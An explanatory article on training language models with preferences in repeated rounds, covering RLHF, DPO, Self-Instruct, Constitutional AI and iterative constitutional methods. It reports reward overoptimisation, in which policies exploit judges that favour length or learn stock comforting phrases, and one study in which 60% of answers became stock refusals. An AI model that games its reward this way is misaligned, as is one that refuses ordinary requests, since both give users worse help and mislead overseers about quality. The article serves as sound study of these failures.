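# Training language models on preferences in repeated rounds, and how the rounds follow changing preferences

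## How a model is trained on preferences, once and in rounds

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Developers first train it to predict the next word across trillions of words, then usually train it further on example answers to instructions (supervised fine-tuning). Preference training adds information that both stages lack, namely which of two passable answers a person would prefer. The model writes answers, a person or a program compares them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside it that training changes) to make answers like the preferred ones more probable. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers can do this once, on a fixed collection of comparisons, or repeat it in rounds, each time with new answers from the newest model.

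Papers call the model being trained the *policy* and write it as $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The *judge* is whatever supplies the feedback. It can be a person, a second model that gives scores, or a language model instructed to compare answers.

### Comparisons and scores

Preference training uses comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two answers, and a record of which answer the judge chose. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says the main reason for collecting comparisons is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The record shows only that one answer was judged better than the other, and both may be wrong.

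*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected preference data. A paid worker typed a request, saw two replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from it. The worker also marked how strong the preference was, but the team discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time. Because people disagree this often, a useful model of choice has to predict the probability that a person will prefer each reply.

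The usual one is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a score $r(x,y)$ and that the gap between two scores fixes the chance of each choice:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sign $\succ$ means "wins against", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between the two scores gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score has no meaning on its own.

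The formula is a simplification that loses some information. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three scores can reproduce their choices. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) surveys a family of methods that drop scores for this reason. A figure of 73% also doesn't show whether every person would choose the first answer 73% of the time, or 73% of people would always choose it and the rest never would.

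Nobody can observe the scores, so developers estimate them with a *reward model*. This is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model whose last layer outputs one number in place of next-word probabilities. Training looks for the weights $\phi$ that make the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

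where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of comparisons, $y_w$ is the winning answer, $y_l$ is the losing one, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. A reward model that puts the winner one point ahead incurs a loss of 0.31 on that pair, and one that puts it a point behind incurs 1.31.

Researchers can check whether people really choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time when the gap is one point. Bai and colleagues found a very close match for reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons. The match was worse among high-scoring answers, which were scarce in their data but become more common with further training.

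### From scores to a new policy

Given a reward model, the obvious next step is to train the policy towards high scores. In practice developers maximise the expected score minus a penalty:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the *reference model*, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own answers, and it is zero when the two models agree. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for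 the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization*: the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, with scores 1 and 0, and the reference model gives each half the time. With $\beta = 1$, a policy that matches the reference model averages a score of 0.5 and has no penalty. A policy that always gives the better answer scores 1, but a penalty of 0.69 reduces that to 0.31. The best policy gives the better answer 73% of the time, and its average score of 0.73 minus a penalty of 0.11 is 0.62. If $\beta$ falls to 0.1, the best policy gives the better answer more than 99.99% of the time.

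The general solution has the same shape. The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by an exponential of the score:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it for a real language model, because it sums over every possible answer. Standard RLHF therefore approaches the optimum by trial and error. A reinforcement learning algorithm samples answers from the policy, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

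Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids both the sampling and the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around, so that it expresses the score in terms of the policy: $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The troublesome $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another, and the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference. Write $h_\theta(x,y)$ for the logarithm of the ratio $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, which is positive when the policy gives an answer more often than the reference does. Putting the difference in scores into the reward model's loss then gives a loss for the policy itself:

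$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

At the start, the policy equals the reference, both ratios are 1, and the loss is 0.69 on every pair. If an update doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the gap becomes 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63. Because the loss depends only on this gap, it can also fall while the winning answer becomes *less* probable, as long as the losing answer's probability falls by a larger factor. Wang and colleagues describe a variant of DPO that adds a term to prevent this.

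In its original form, DPO is the clearest example of *single-pass training*, meaning preference training on one fixed set of comparisons, with no new answers judged afterwards. The reference model writes pairs of answers, and people label them. Often the developer instead reuses a public dataset, whose answers another model may have written.

### What a second round changes

A round has three steps:

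1. **Generate.** The current policy writes two or more answers to each of a set of prompts.
2. **Judge.** A person, a reward model or another language model compares or scores the answers.
3. **Update.** An algorithm such as DPO or reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights.

Meta has run this cycle on a commercial product. Between January 2024 and September 2025, it built 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026, *CharacterFlywheel*). After releasing a version, the team gathered conversations with it, asked annotators which of two replies was more engaging, trained Bradley-Terry reward models on the annotators' choices, and used the reward models to train the next version. Engagement is quite different from helpfulness or honesty, but the training method is the same whichever of them the judge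 rewards.

The most visible change in a second round is that the answers being compared come from the policy that round one produced, rather than from the reference model or an unrelated source as in single-pass training. Comparisons between answers by the current version of the model are called *on-policy data*, though Lambert notes that people who collect preference data use the term loosely, for answers from the same family of models. As the answers improve, choosing between them gets harder. Meta gathered over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches for an earlier chat model, and *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the share of pairs annotators found nearly equal rose sharply from the early batches to the late ones.

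The developer may or may not retrain the reward model between rounds. Bai and colleagues, who worked in roughly weekly rounds for about five weeks, trained new reward models each time on the old and new comparisons together. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a recipe that trained the reward model on all the comparisons to date but used only the latest batches for DPO. Leaving the reward model alone saves money, but its scores are then based on comparisons between answers that the policy no longer produces. Developers can also change what they ask human judges. In Meta's character project, the team changed its annotators' questionnaire over time as it added features and found new faults.

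The effect of repeated rounds depends on the choice of reference model. Standard RLHF freezes the reference after supervised fine-tuning. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead starts each further iteration from the last policy and also makes that policy the new reference. In the two-answer example, with $\beta = 1$ and unchanged scores, round one raises the probability of the better answer from 50% to 73%. If round two keeps the original reference, the best policy is still at 73%. If each round instead takes the previous round's policy as its reference, the probability rises to 88% in round two and 95% in round three. After $k$ such rounds, the result is exactly what a single pass with $\beta/k$ would have given. Some of the apparent benefit of repetition may therefore come from a weaker penalty, and a fair comparison with single-pass training has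 to allow for that.

There are still practical reasons to move the reference. Wang and colleagues describe long reinforcement learning runs that stalled because the penalty for distance from a fixed reference grew to outweigh the reward. The method they describe restarts progress by resetting the reference to a recent copy of the policy. Bai and colleagues instead trained a new policy in each round, so only the comparisons carried over from one round to the next.

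### Rounds, gradient steps and online training

A round usually contains many *gradient steps*, each of which is one small change to the weights, calculated from one batch of examples. Training regimes differ in how many gradient steps they take before the policy writes new answers. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) defines its online setting as one in which the current policy writes a new set of answers after every $T$ gradient steps, replacing the old set.

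In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) use an adjustable setting, $s$, for the number of steps between refreshes of the model that generates the answers.

| Regime | Who writes the answers | When new answers arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Offline (single-pass) | The starting model, or other models | Never ($s = \infty$) |
| Iterative (rounds) | The policy from the end of the last round | After a full pass through the data |
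| Semi-online | A recent copy of the policy | Every few steps ($s$ = 5, 10 or 100 in their tests) |
| Fully online | The current policy | At every step ($s = 1$) |

They ran DPO at several settings on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using prompts from real users. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of a baseline system, the model won 27% of comparisons before DPO. Offline DPO raised that to 53%, refreshing every ten steps to 82%, and refreshing at every step to 83%. Refreshing every ten steps therefore gave nearly all of the improvement over offline training that refreshing at every step did. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, places this kind of preference training between offline training and full reinforcement learning. It adds that in every setting except the offline one, the policy can learn only from answers it produces.

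*Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) observes that the field has no agreed definition of "online". Bai and colleagues used the word for their weekly rounds, while some researchers classify RLHF with a frozen reward model as offline, even though the policy writes new answers at every step. Their view is reasonable, because fully online training can refresh the answers thousands of times without asking people what they want. In the AlpacaEval experiment, for example, one ready-made reward model, which never changed, judged all the training answers, and no person judged any of them. Rounds that go back to human judges are slower, but they collect new judgments from people.

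### A fixed target and a moving one

Repeated training raises the separate questions of whether the model has drifted away from users' preferences and whether those preferences have changed. Suppose that in January 70% of users choose a short answer over a long one, and the model writes short answers. By June, after several rounds, users are unhappy with it. They may still want short answers while the model has begun to write long ones, which is *drift*. Or 70% of users may now choose the long answer while the model still writes short ones. This is *preference change*, and the model's own answers may have helped cause it.

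In both cases people choose the model's answers less often than before, but the two cases call for opposite treatment. A penalty for moving away from the January model limits the damage in the first case and delays the correction in the second. A reward model frozen in January still approximates the right target in the first case, but in the second it represents the wrong target, and more training against it will not help.

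## Self-Instruct and Constitutional AI, and what each of them repeats

Researchers call many training methods "iterative" or "self-improving" even when they don't repeat the full round of generating, judging and updating. A loop can repeat one of three things. In *prompt growth*, a model writes new tasks, adds them to a collection, and draws on it to write more. In *answer revision*, a model rewrites the same answer several times. In *retraining*, the weights change, and the changed model writes or selects the material for the next update. The weights stay frozen during prompt growth and answer revision, so the model cannot improve or drift between repeats. Mistakes can still accumulate in the text it produces, and they reach the weights when someone trains on that text.

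Self-Instruct and Constitutional AI, both from 2022, are the best-known methods in which a model helps produce its own training data. Self-Instruct mainly repeats the step of generating new prompts, while Constitutional AI mainly repeats the step of revising answers. Neither restarted the whole process with the trained model.

### Prompt growth in Self-Instruct

GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, could continue a text but rarely followed instructions. Teaching it to do so normally required people to write thousands of examples. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write nearly all of them instead.

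The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example. At each step they showed GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two it had written earlier, and GPT-3 added new ones. It then wrote an input and an output for each new instruction. For classification tasks, it picked the label first and then wrote a matching input, because writing the input first skewed the examples toward one label. In grammar error detection, for instance, GPT-3 usually wrote grammatical sentences.

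Self-Instruct added a new instruction to the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction already there was below 0.7. ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order. If the pool held only "Write a poem about the sea", the filter would reject "Write a poem about the moon", which shares five of its six words and has a similarity of 0.83. It would accept "Write a short story about the moon", which has a similarity of 0.62. Other rules removed instructions about images and outputs that only repeated the input, but no step checked whether an answer was correct.

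The loop produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples. One of the researchers checked 200 of them. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, but the output was acceptable in only 58%, and 54% of the examples were valid in every field.

The team then fine-tuned the original GPT-3 once on the whole collection. On 119 unseen tasks, its ROUGE-L score, which here measures overlap with a reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100, rose by 33 points, from 6.8 to 39.9. This was close to the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT model that OpenAI had trained with human-labelled data. Data with so many errors could still help this much because GPT-3 before fine-tuning mostly wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop when an answer was complete. Even an example with a wrong answer can teach the model to give a short answer of the right type. Wang and colleagues similarly note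 that most of the faulty examples were partly correct or at least in the right format.

When people rated the model on 252 new, practical instructions, the gains from generating more training instructions had almost levelled off by 16,000, less than a third of the final number. Having a stronger OpenAI model rewrite the outputs, with the prompts unchanged, improved results by a further 10%. Self-Instruct isn't preference training, because nobody compared answers at any point. The same GPT-3 model generated instructions throughout.

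### Answer revision in Constitutional AI

Anthropic's method replaces people's judgments about harmful answers with a *constitution*, a written list of principles. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) began with a model trained on human feedback only to be helpful, so it would often help with a crime. They gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, then told it to criticise each answer against a principle and rewrite it.

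One prompt asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The model first advised going at a busy time and taking small items such as candy and gum. Its first critique identified this as practical help with a crime, and its first revision advised against theft and suggested food banks and assistance programmes. The second critique found nothing wrong, and the second revision hardly changed the text. The third critique called for stronger condemnation, and the third revision added a plea not to commit a crime. The fourth critique said that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although nothing in the request suggested that a child was asking. The fourth revision then removed the legal point, partly undoing the third. Almost all of the improvement came from the first revision.

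In other samples too, the first revision usually removed most of the harmful content, though the critiques were often inaccurate. In the largest models, skipping the critique and asking directly for a revision made no noticeable difference to harmlessness.

The Constitutional AI team ran this procedure on 182,831 prompts. A language model had written about three quarters of them, so the method also expands the prompt set a little. For each prompt, the model revised its answer four times, each time using one of 16 principles drawn at random. The team then fine-tuned a pretrained model, not the one that had written the revisions, in one pass on all the revisions together with ordinary helpful answers. No model trained on the revisions was used to write more of them.

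Bai and colleagues measured the effect of repeated revision by scoring each version of the answers with reward models trained on human comparisons. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision, while helpfulness scores fell. The rise is somewhat uncertain because Anthropic had earlier found that reward models become less reliable at high scores. The fall is partly intended, since the requests were for harmful help that a good answer would withhold. How the trained model handles ordinary requests is a better test of whether it became less helpful.

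### One pass of AI comparisons

Revision only prepared the model for the second stage, which resembles standard RLHF except that a language model compares the answers to harmful prompts. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt. Another language model read both along with a principle, drawn at random from a second set of 16, and chose the better one. One principle was to prefer what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say. The team trained a reward model on these 182,831 AI comparisons, together with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, and then used the reward model for reinforcement learning.

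The label on each AI comparison was a probability rather than a win or loss. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that exactly fits a label of 60% puts the two scores $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ apart, whereas a label of 99% puts them 4.6 apart. In the earlier two-answer example with $\beta = 1$, the best policy then gives the favoured answer 60% of the time in the first case and 99% in the second, matching the judge's confidence. When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the policy learned to give more extreme answers. Limiting the labels to between 40% and 60% gave better results.

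Crowdworkers found the final model less harmful than models trained on human judgments of harm, and it almost never dodged a sensitive question. But versions trained too much were too harsh towards people who sent harmful prompts, or added the same comforting phrases to most answers, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". This is *overoptimisation*, in which training keeps raising the judge's score after the answers have stopped improving. Rewording the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, though the team checked this only by reading samples.

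During reinforcement learning, the policy wrote new answers as its weights changed, but the reward model stayed the same. Bai and colleagues proposed repeating this stage with new AI comparisons to keep the reward model up to date with the policy's current answers, but left that to future work.

### The same recipe on a small model

Anthropic's largest model in these experiments had 52 billion parameters. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, tried the method on Llama 3-8B, which has about a sixth as many. The replication used one critique and one revision for each of roughly 10,000 training conversations, then DPO on about 5,000 comparisons that OpenAI's GPT-4o judged.

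On a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the share of successful attacks fell by about 40%, from 71% to 42%. The average score on MT-Bench, a test of ordinary two-turn conversations, fell by just under 10%, from 6.05 to 5.46. These requests were not harmful, so the lower score is a real loss of quality. Most of the loss came in the second turn, where the score fell from 5.28 to 4.28, compared with a fall from 6.84 to 6.63 in the first.

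The trained model also ended some answers by repeating a polite farewell over and over. Zhang calls this model collapse, a term for the decay of models trained repeatedly on generated text, although here there had been only one pass. Zhang traces the fault to strings of repeated emojis in the revisions, which the model had learned to imitate. This is ordinary fitting to flawed data, and cleaning the revisions might have prevented it. Zhang also suggests that self-improvement emerges only in larger models, but the experiment didn't test any, and it differed from Anthropic's in its algorithm, judge and amount of data.

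### Retraining twice in instruction backtranslation

Some methods of the same period did use the trained model to prepare its own next update. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023), Li, Yu and colleagues at Meta started with 3,200 human-written examples and 502,000 passages from the web. They trained one model to predict an instruction that a given passage would answer. For a recipe, for example, it might produce a request for that recipe. This gave half a million candidate examples of very uneven quality.

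A second model, fine-tuned only on the 3,200 human examples, rated every candidate on a five-point scale. The team kept the best ones and trained a new model on them together with the human examples. That model rated the same candidates again, and the team trained the final model on the new selection, which contained about 42,000 examples in the strictest version.

The weights changed twice after the first fine-tuning, so this is retraining, but not a complete round, because the candidates stayed the same and only their ratings and the resulting selection changed. All the answers were passages from the web, so the model never trained on answers it had written, which protects the process from one source of decay. Without the selection, adding more candidates did not improve instruction following. Self-rewarding models later extended the idea by having a model rate answers that it wrote itself.

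### Repeating the constitutional cycle

There is little evidence on repeating the constitutional cycle. Four studies from 2024 and 2025 retrained models to follow written principles over several rounds. All repeated some form of fine-tuning, but none followed Anthropic's proposal to update a reward model with new AI comparisons in each round.

*IterAlign* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes the method closest to Anthropic's supervised stage. The model answers a batch of prompts designed to draw out bad answers, and GPT-3.5 flags those it finds. GPT-4 then writes new principles to address the faults, the model revises its answers to follow them, and the team fine-tunes it on the revisions before moving to the next batch. In a run with the 7-billion-parameter model Vicuna, 81 batches contained bad answers and led to an update. The principles became narrower over time. Early ones ruled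 out support for illegal or violent acts, while a late set required the model to double-check its arithmetic.

Vicuna's harmlessness score in that run rose from 79% to 93%, while helpfulness and honesty fluctuated. The test has only 58 questions, so the rise was from 46 correct answers to 54. Chen and colleagues trained each model only once and ran no significance tests. They also report that one Llama 2 model overtook Meta's own RLHF version, with an overall score of 0.814. That can't be right, because 0.814 is also the highest of the four category scores behind it, and the other three are below 0.70. The human evaluation is more encouraging, with the share of satisfactory answers to a set of questions about common falsehoods rising from 28% to 56% for one 13-billion-parameter model and from 29% to 44% for another.

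IterAlign also depends heavily on its judge. After the model revised its answers, GPT-3.5 found no bad ones left. The answers may have been good, or they may still have had faults that GPT-3.5 couldn't detect and the loop therefore can't correct.

Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, removed the judge from training altogether. In their method, SAMI, the model answers one prompt $x$ under several constitutions $c_1,\dots,c_C$. Training then makes each answer $y_j$ more probable under the constitution that produced it than under the others, by raising the average of

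$$\log \frac{\pi(y_j\mid x,c_j)}{\frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C}\pi(y_j\mid x,c_k)}$$

and of a matching term that compares different answers under one constitution. With two constitutions, an answer that is equally probable under both adds 0. If it is three times as probable under its own constitution it adds 0.41, and the maximum is 0.69. The formula measures how closely an answer is tied to its constitution, which is not the same as how good it is, and pushing it too far produces gibberish. The team guarded against this by making only a few updates in the early rounds.

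After three rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to those of the untrained Mistral 7B in 66% of comparisons on helpfulness prompts and 77% on harmlessness prompts. The figures were 54% and 57% against the version of Mistral 7B that its developer had tuned to follow instructions. Each test used 250 prompts, so 54% is hard to distinguish from an even split.

Neither study shows what happens when the rounds continue on the same principles. *Step-On-Feet Tuning* (2024) describes runs of three, five and seven rounds with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. In each round, the model answered new prompts with the help of 16 human-written principles and a few sample answers, and was then trained to give the same answers without the principles or samples. In the first attempt, two of the five sample answers were refusals, and by the third round 60% of the model's answers were stock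 refusals. A larger pool of 48 samples, only five of them refusals, cut this to 23%. Because the new pool was also more varied, the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from the variety and how much from the smaller share of refusals.

With the larger pool, accuracy on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness rose from 40.8% after one pass to 43.1% after three rounds and 45.5% after five, then fell to 44.8% after seven. The score on a broader test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness fell from 70.5% after one pass to 67.9% after seven rounds. Sorting the prompts from easy to hard kept that score at about 71%. The quality of written answers improved for three to five rounds and then declined, and the answers grew shorter.

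The most careful of the four studies has a similar turning point. In *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2025) had three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters generate their own principles over four rounds. The model writes an answer, is given a good reference answer, and generates a principle that would have improved its attempt, such as "directness". It then revises the attempt without access to the reference. The team keeps the revision only if it is closer to the reference than the first attempt was, and trains the model to reproduce the sequence of attempt, principle and revision. By the third round, win rates on AlpacaEval had risen by about 9 points on average. In the fourth, two of the models stayed level or slipped slightly, while the other continued to improve.

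| Method | Who writes the principles | Rounds | What decides which answers to train on |
|---|---|---|---|
| IterAlign | GPT-4 | 81 updates in one run | GPT-3.5 flags bad answers for revision |
| SAMI | Another language model | 3 | No selection |
| Step-On-Feet Tuning | People | 3, 5 or 7 | No selection |
| Latent principle discovery | The model being trained | 4 | Closeness to a reference answer |

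Ramji and colleagues also fine-tuned the models directly on the reference answers, which left AlpacaEval scores almost unchanged, so copying good answers can't explain the gain. But this fine-tuning used 50,000 prompts in one pass, while the four rounds used 80,000 in total. A single pass over all 80,000 with the principle method would show how much the repetition contributes.

Later work has mostly run its training stages once, in sequence. *Open Character Training* (2025), which gives models 11 personas, has three stages. People write a constitution, train the model on preference pairs with DPO, and then fine-tune it on texts in which it reflects on itself. *Thomson* (2026) describes a stage called Constitutional DPO, in which experts edit or rewrite a model's answers to fit a public constitution. Training then makes one pass over pairs in which the experts' version is preferred to the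 original.

Answer revision can also be done without training. In *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model drafts an answer with the constitution in its prompt, rates the draft from 1 to 5 on each principle, and revises it only if a rating is too low. Anthropic's procedure always made four revisions, even when a critique found nothing to correct. Skipping needless revisions saves computation and avoids damaging a good answer. Bell and colleagues also show that the drafts and revisions can serve as data for later fine-tuning. Repeating this fine-tuning with each new model would turn answer revision into a retraining method.

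The constitution can also change between rounds. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, propose a process for citizens to keep revising it. They tested the process in a simulation of citizens and a committee, but assumed that developers could train a model to follow whatever text the process produced.

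## Why fresh feedback can beat a single pass

Training in rounds costs more than a single pass, so a developer needs a reason to expect better results. The usual argument has three premises:

1. A judge is reliable only on answers similar to those it learned from.
2. Training moves the policy away from those answers.
3. New labels on the policy's new answers make the judge reliable there too.

If all three hold, a policy trained against the updated judge should do better than one trained against the original. Researchers call the underlying problem *distribution shift*, because the judge has to score answers from a different distribution than the one its training data came from.

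### An example with word counts

Suppose the quality of an answer depends only on its length, and an answer of $w$ words has a true quality of

$$q(w) = \frac{w}{100} - \frac{w^2}{40000}$$

In a simple example, an answer's quality rises with length to a peak of 1 at 200 words, then falls. People have scored a 50-word answer at 0.44 and a 150-word answer at 0.94. A judge that fits a straight line to these two points adds 0.005 for every extra word. It ranks the two answers correctly, but it scores a 600-word answer at about 3.2, when its true quality is −3. A policy trained against this judge will write longer and longer answers, and its score will keep rising even as quality falls past 200 words.

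More labels at 50 and 150 words would not help, because the line already passes through both points. One label at 600 words adds a third point, which is enough to determine a parabola. A judge that can fit a curve then recovers the true formula and finds the peak at 200 words, even though it has no label at that length. A judge that can only fit straight lines is still wrong, but its best-fitting line now slopes downwards, so it now scores the shortest possible answers highest.

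The new label also has to come from people or another source that tracks true quality. If the developer asks the old judge to score the 600-word answer, it gives 3.2 again and nothing changes. People also usually supply comparisons rather than scores, so each label is less informative than in this example. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 150-word answer beats the 50-word one 62% of the time and the 600-word one 98% of the time, and estimating those percentages takes many comparisons.

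### How far a judge's accuracy reaches

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained an 11-billion-parameter model for each of four public datasets to stand in for the human raters. They relabelled each dataset with its model and trained a much smaller judge on the new labels. As a policy trained against the judge moved away from the original data, the judge agreed with the large model less and less often.

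Anthropic's 2022 RLHF project found a similar decline. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a preference model on each half. They then trained policies against one model and used the other only to score them. The two models' scores agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores. The true overestimate may have been larger, since the two models could share some faults.

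In one example, Anthropic's judges failed on unfamiliar text. Someone asks how a US presidential election works. One answer admits to not knowing, and the other is a fluent explanation that gives the number of electors as 270 instead of 538. The judges strongly preferred the second. They had been trained only on answers written by models, but Anthropic's researchers had written this one by hand, which may explain the error.

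The first premise holds only to a degree, though. Nearly all the training data for these judges came from 52-billion-parameter models, yet policies less than a fiftieth of that size still improved when trained against the judges.

The second premise is less doubtful. Anthropic's penalty for moving away from the starting model was so weak that it usually took less than 0.1 points off the score. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF Workflow* that the average answer in Anthropic's runs became more than $e^{25}$ (about 70 billion) times as probable as under the starting model. Small changes multiply over a long answer, so raising the probability of each of 100 successive words by 28% is enough to produce an increase of about this size.

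### Anthropic's weekly rounds

Bai and colleagues ran weekly rounds to give the judge more of the very good answers that the early data lacked. In each round, they retrained the judge and the policy on all the comparisons so far. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, they gave the workers several versions of the policy at once.

By the end they had three sets of helpfulness comparisons, each with better answers than the last. The table shows how often their final judge picked the same answer as the workers on test comparisons from each source.

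| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Final judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 44,000 | 74% |
| The starting model's best answer out of several (usually 16), picked by an early judge | 52,000 | 70% |
| Policies from the weekly rounds | 22,000 | 67% |

Bai and colleagues attribute the judge's falling accuracy to the difficulty of choosing between two good answers. The judge had learned from all three sources, so it was not out of date on any of them. The fall therefore has a different cause from the similar decline that Tang and colleagues measured.

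Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the weekly data to an earlier one trained without it, but the newer policy also had about 20% more data and better training settings. The team therefore ran a controlled test with two 52-billion-parameter policies, using the same total amount of data and the same settings for both. One learned from the 44,000 comparisons of the starting model's answers, and the other from about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

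This is good evidence that labels on better answers help more than extra labels on old ones, but weaker evidence that repetition itself helps. A third of the second dataset came from the starting model, and another third came from picking that model's best answers, which doesn't require updating the policy. Only the last third came from policies trained with reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues also mention that their pool of workers changed during the project and probably improved in quality, which may also have made the later labels better.

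Even with the new labels, the judge still predicted larger improvements than the crowdworkers' choices showed. Much of the difference arose because, during training, the policy added one reply to a conversation that other models had begun, whereas in the tests the workers talked to the competing models from the first message. Fresh feedback on answers can therefore leave the judge's predictions inaccurate if the prompts are unlike those in real use.

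### Llama 3 and an open recipe

Meta followed the same approach at a larger scale. After building Llama 2 in successive versions, it put Llama 3 through six rounds of further training, collecting new comparisons and example answers in each. Annotators compared answers from two models, and Meta made the prompts harder as the models improved. Meta used the latest batches of comparisons for DPO because the answers in them were closest to what the current model would write. But the prompts, example answers and models all changed between rounds, so Llama 3's success can't show how much the repetition contributed.

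Few groups outside the large companies can pay people to label answers in every round. Dong and colleagues published a recipe that instead uses a reward model trained on a broad mix of public comparison data. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model they had fine-tuned and ran three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. In each round, the policy generated several answers to every prompt, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained the policy on these pairs. Each round continued from the last policy, but the reference model stayed the same throughout, so the gain can't come from a moving reference weakening the penalty.

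On a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for answer length, the model won 10.2% of comparisons before preference training, 22.5% after a single pass of DPO, and 31.3% after the three rounds. Part of the three rounds' advantage over the single pass may come from the judge's training data. Later work on DPO notes that a judge trained on a large outside dataset gives the rounds information that a single pass over a smaller dataset lacks.

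The choice of reward model mattered more than the repetition. Dong and colleagues repeated the three rounds with UltraRM-13B, a reward model with a stronger preference for long answers. The resulting model won 20.7% of comparisons, fewer than the model trained with a single pass of DPO, and its answers were also longer, much as in the word-count example. Their own reward model also favoured length, though less strongly. When they subtracted 0.001 points for each character, the answers became 42% shorter and the win rate rose from 31.3% to 38.1%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that doesn't correct for length, the same change lowered the score from 29.1 to 22.1.

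### Equal numbers of labels

Repeated rounds can beat a single pass without using more labels. Anthropic's controlled test showed this for one pair of policies, and *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) showed it with up to 200,000 simulated labels. A reward model based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro replaced the human raters in both training and the final test. The policy, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, had no direct access to that model's scores and learned from a separate reward model fitted to the simulated raters' choices.

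The single-pass version collected every label on answers from the starting model. After every 25,600 labels, the periodic version trained a new reward model and a new policy on everything collected so far, then used the new policy to write the next answers. The online version updated both models after every 64 labels. With the same number of labels, the periodic and online versions did much better than the single pass.

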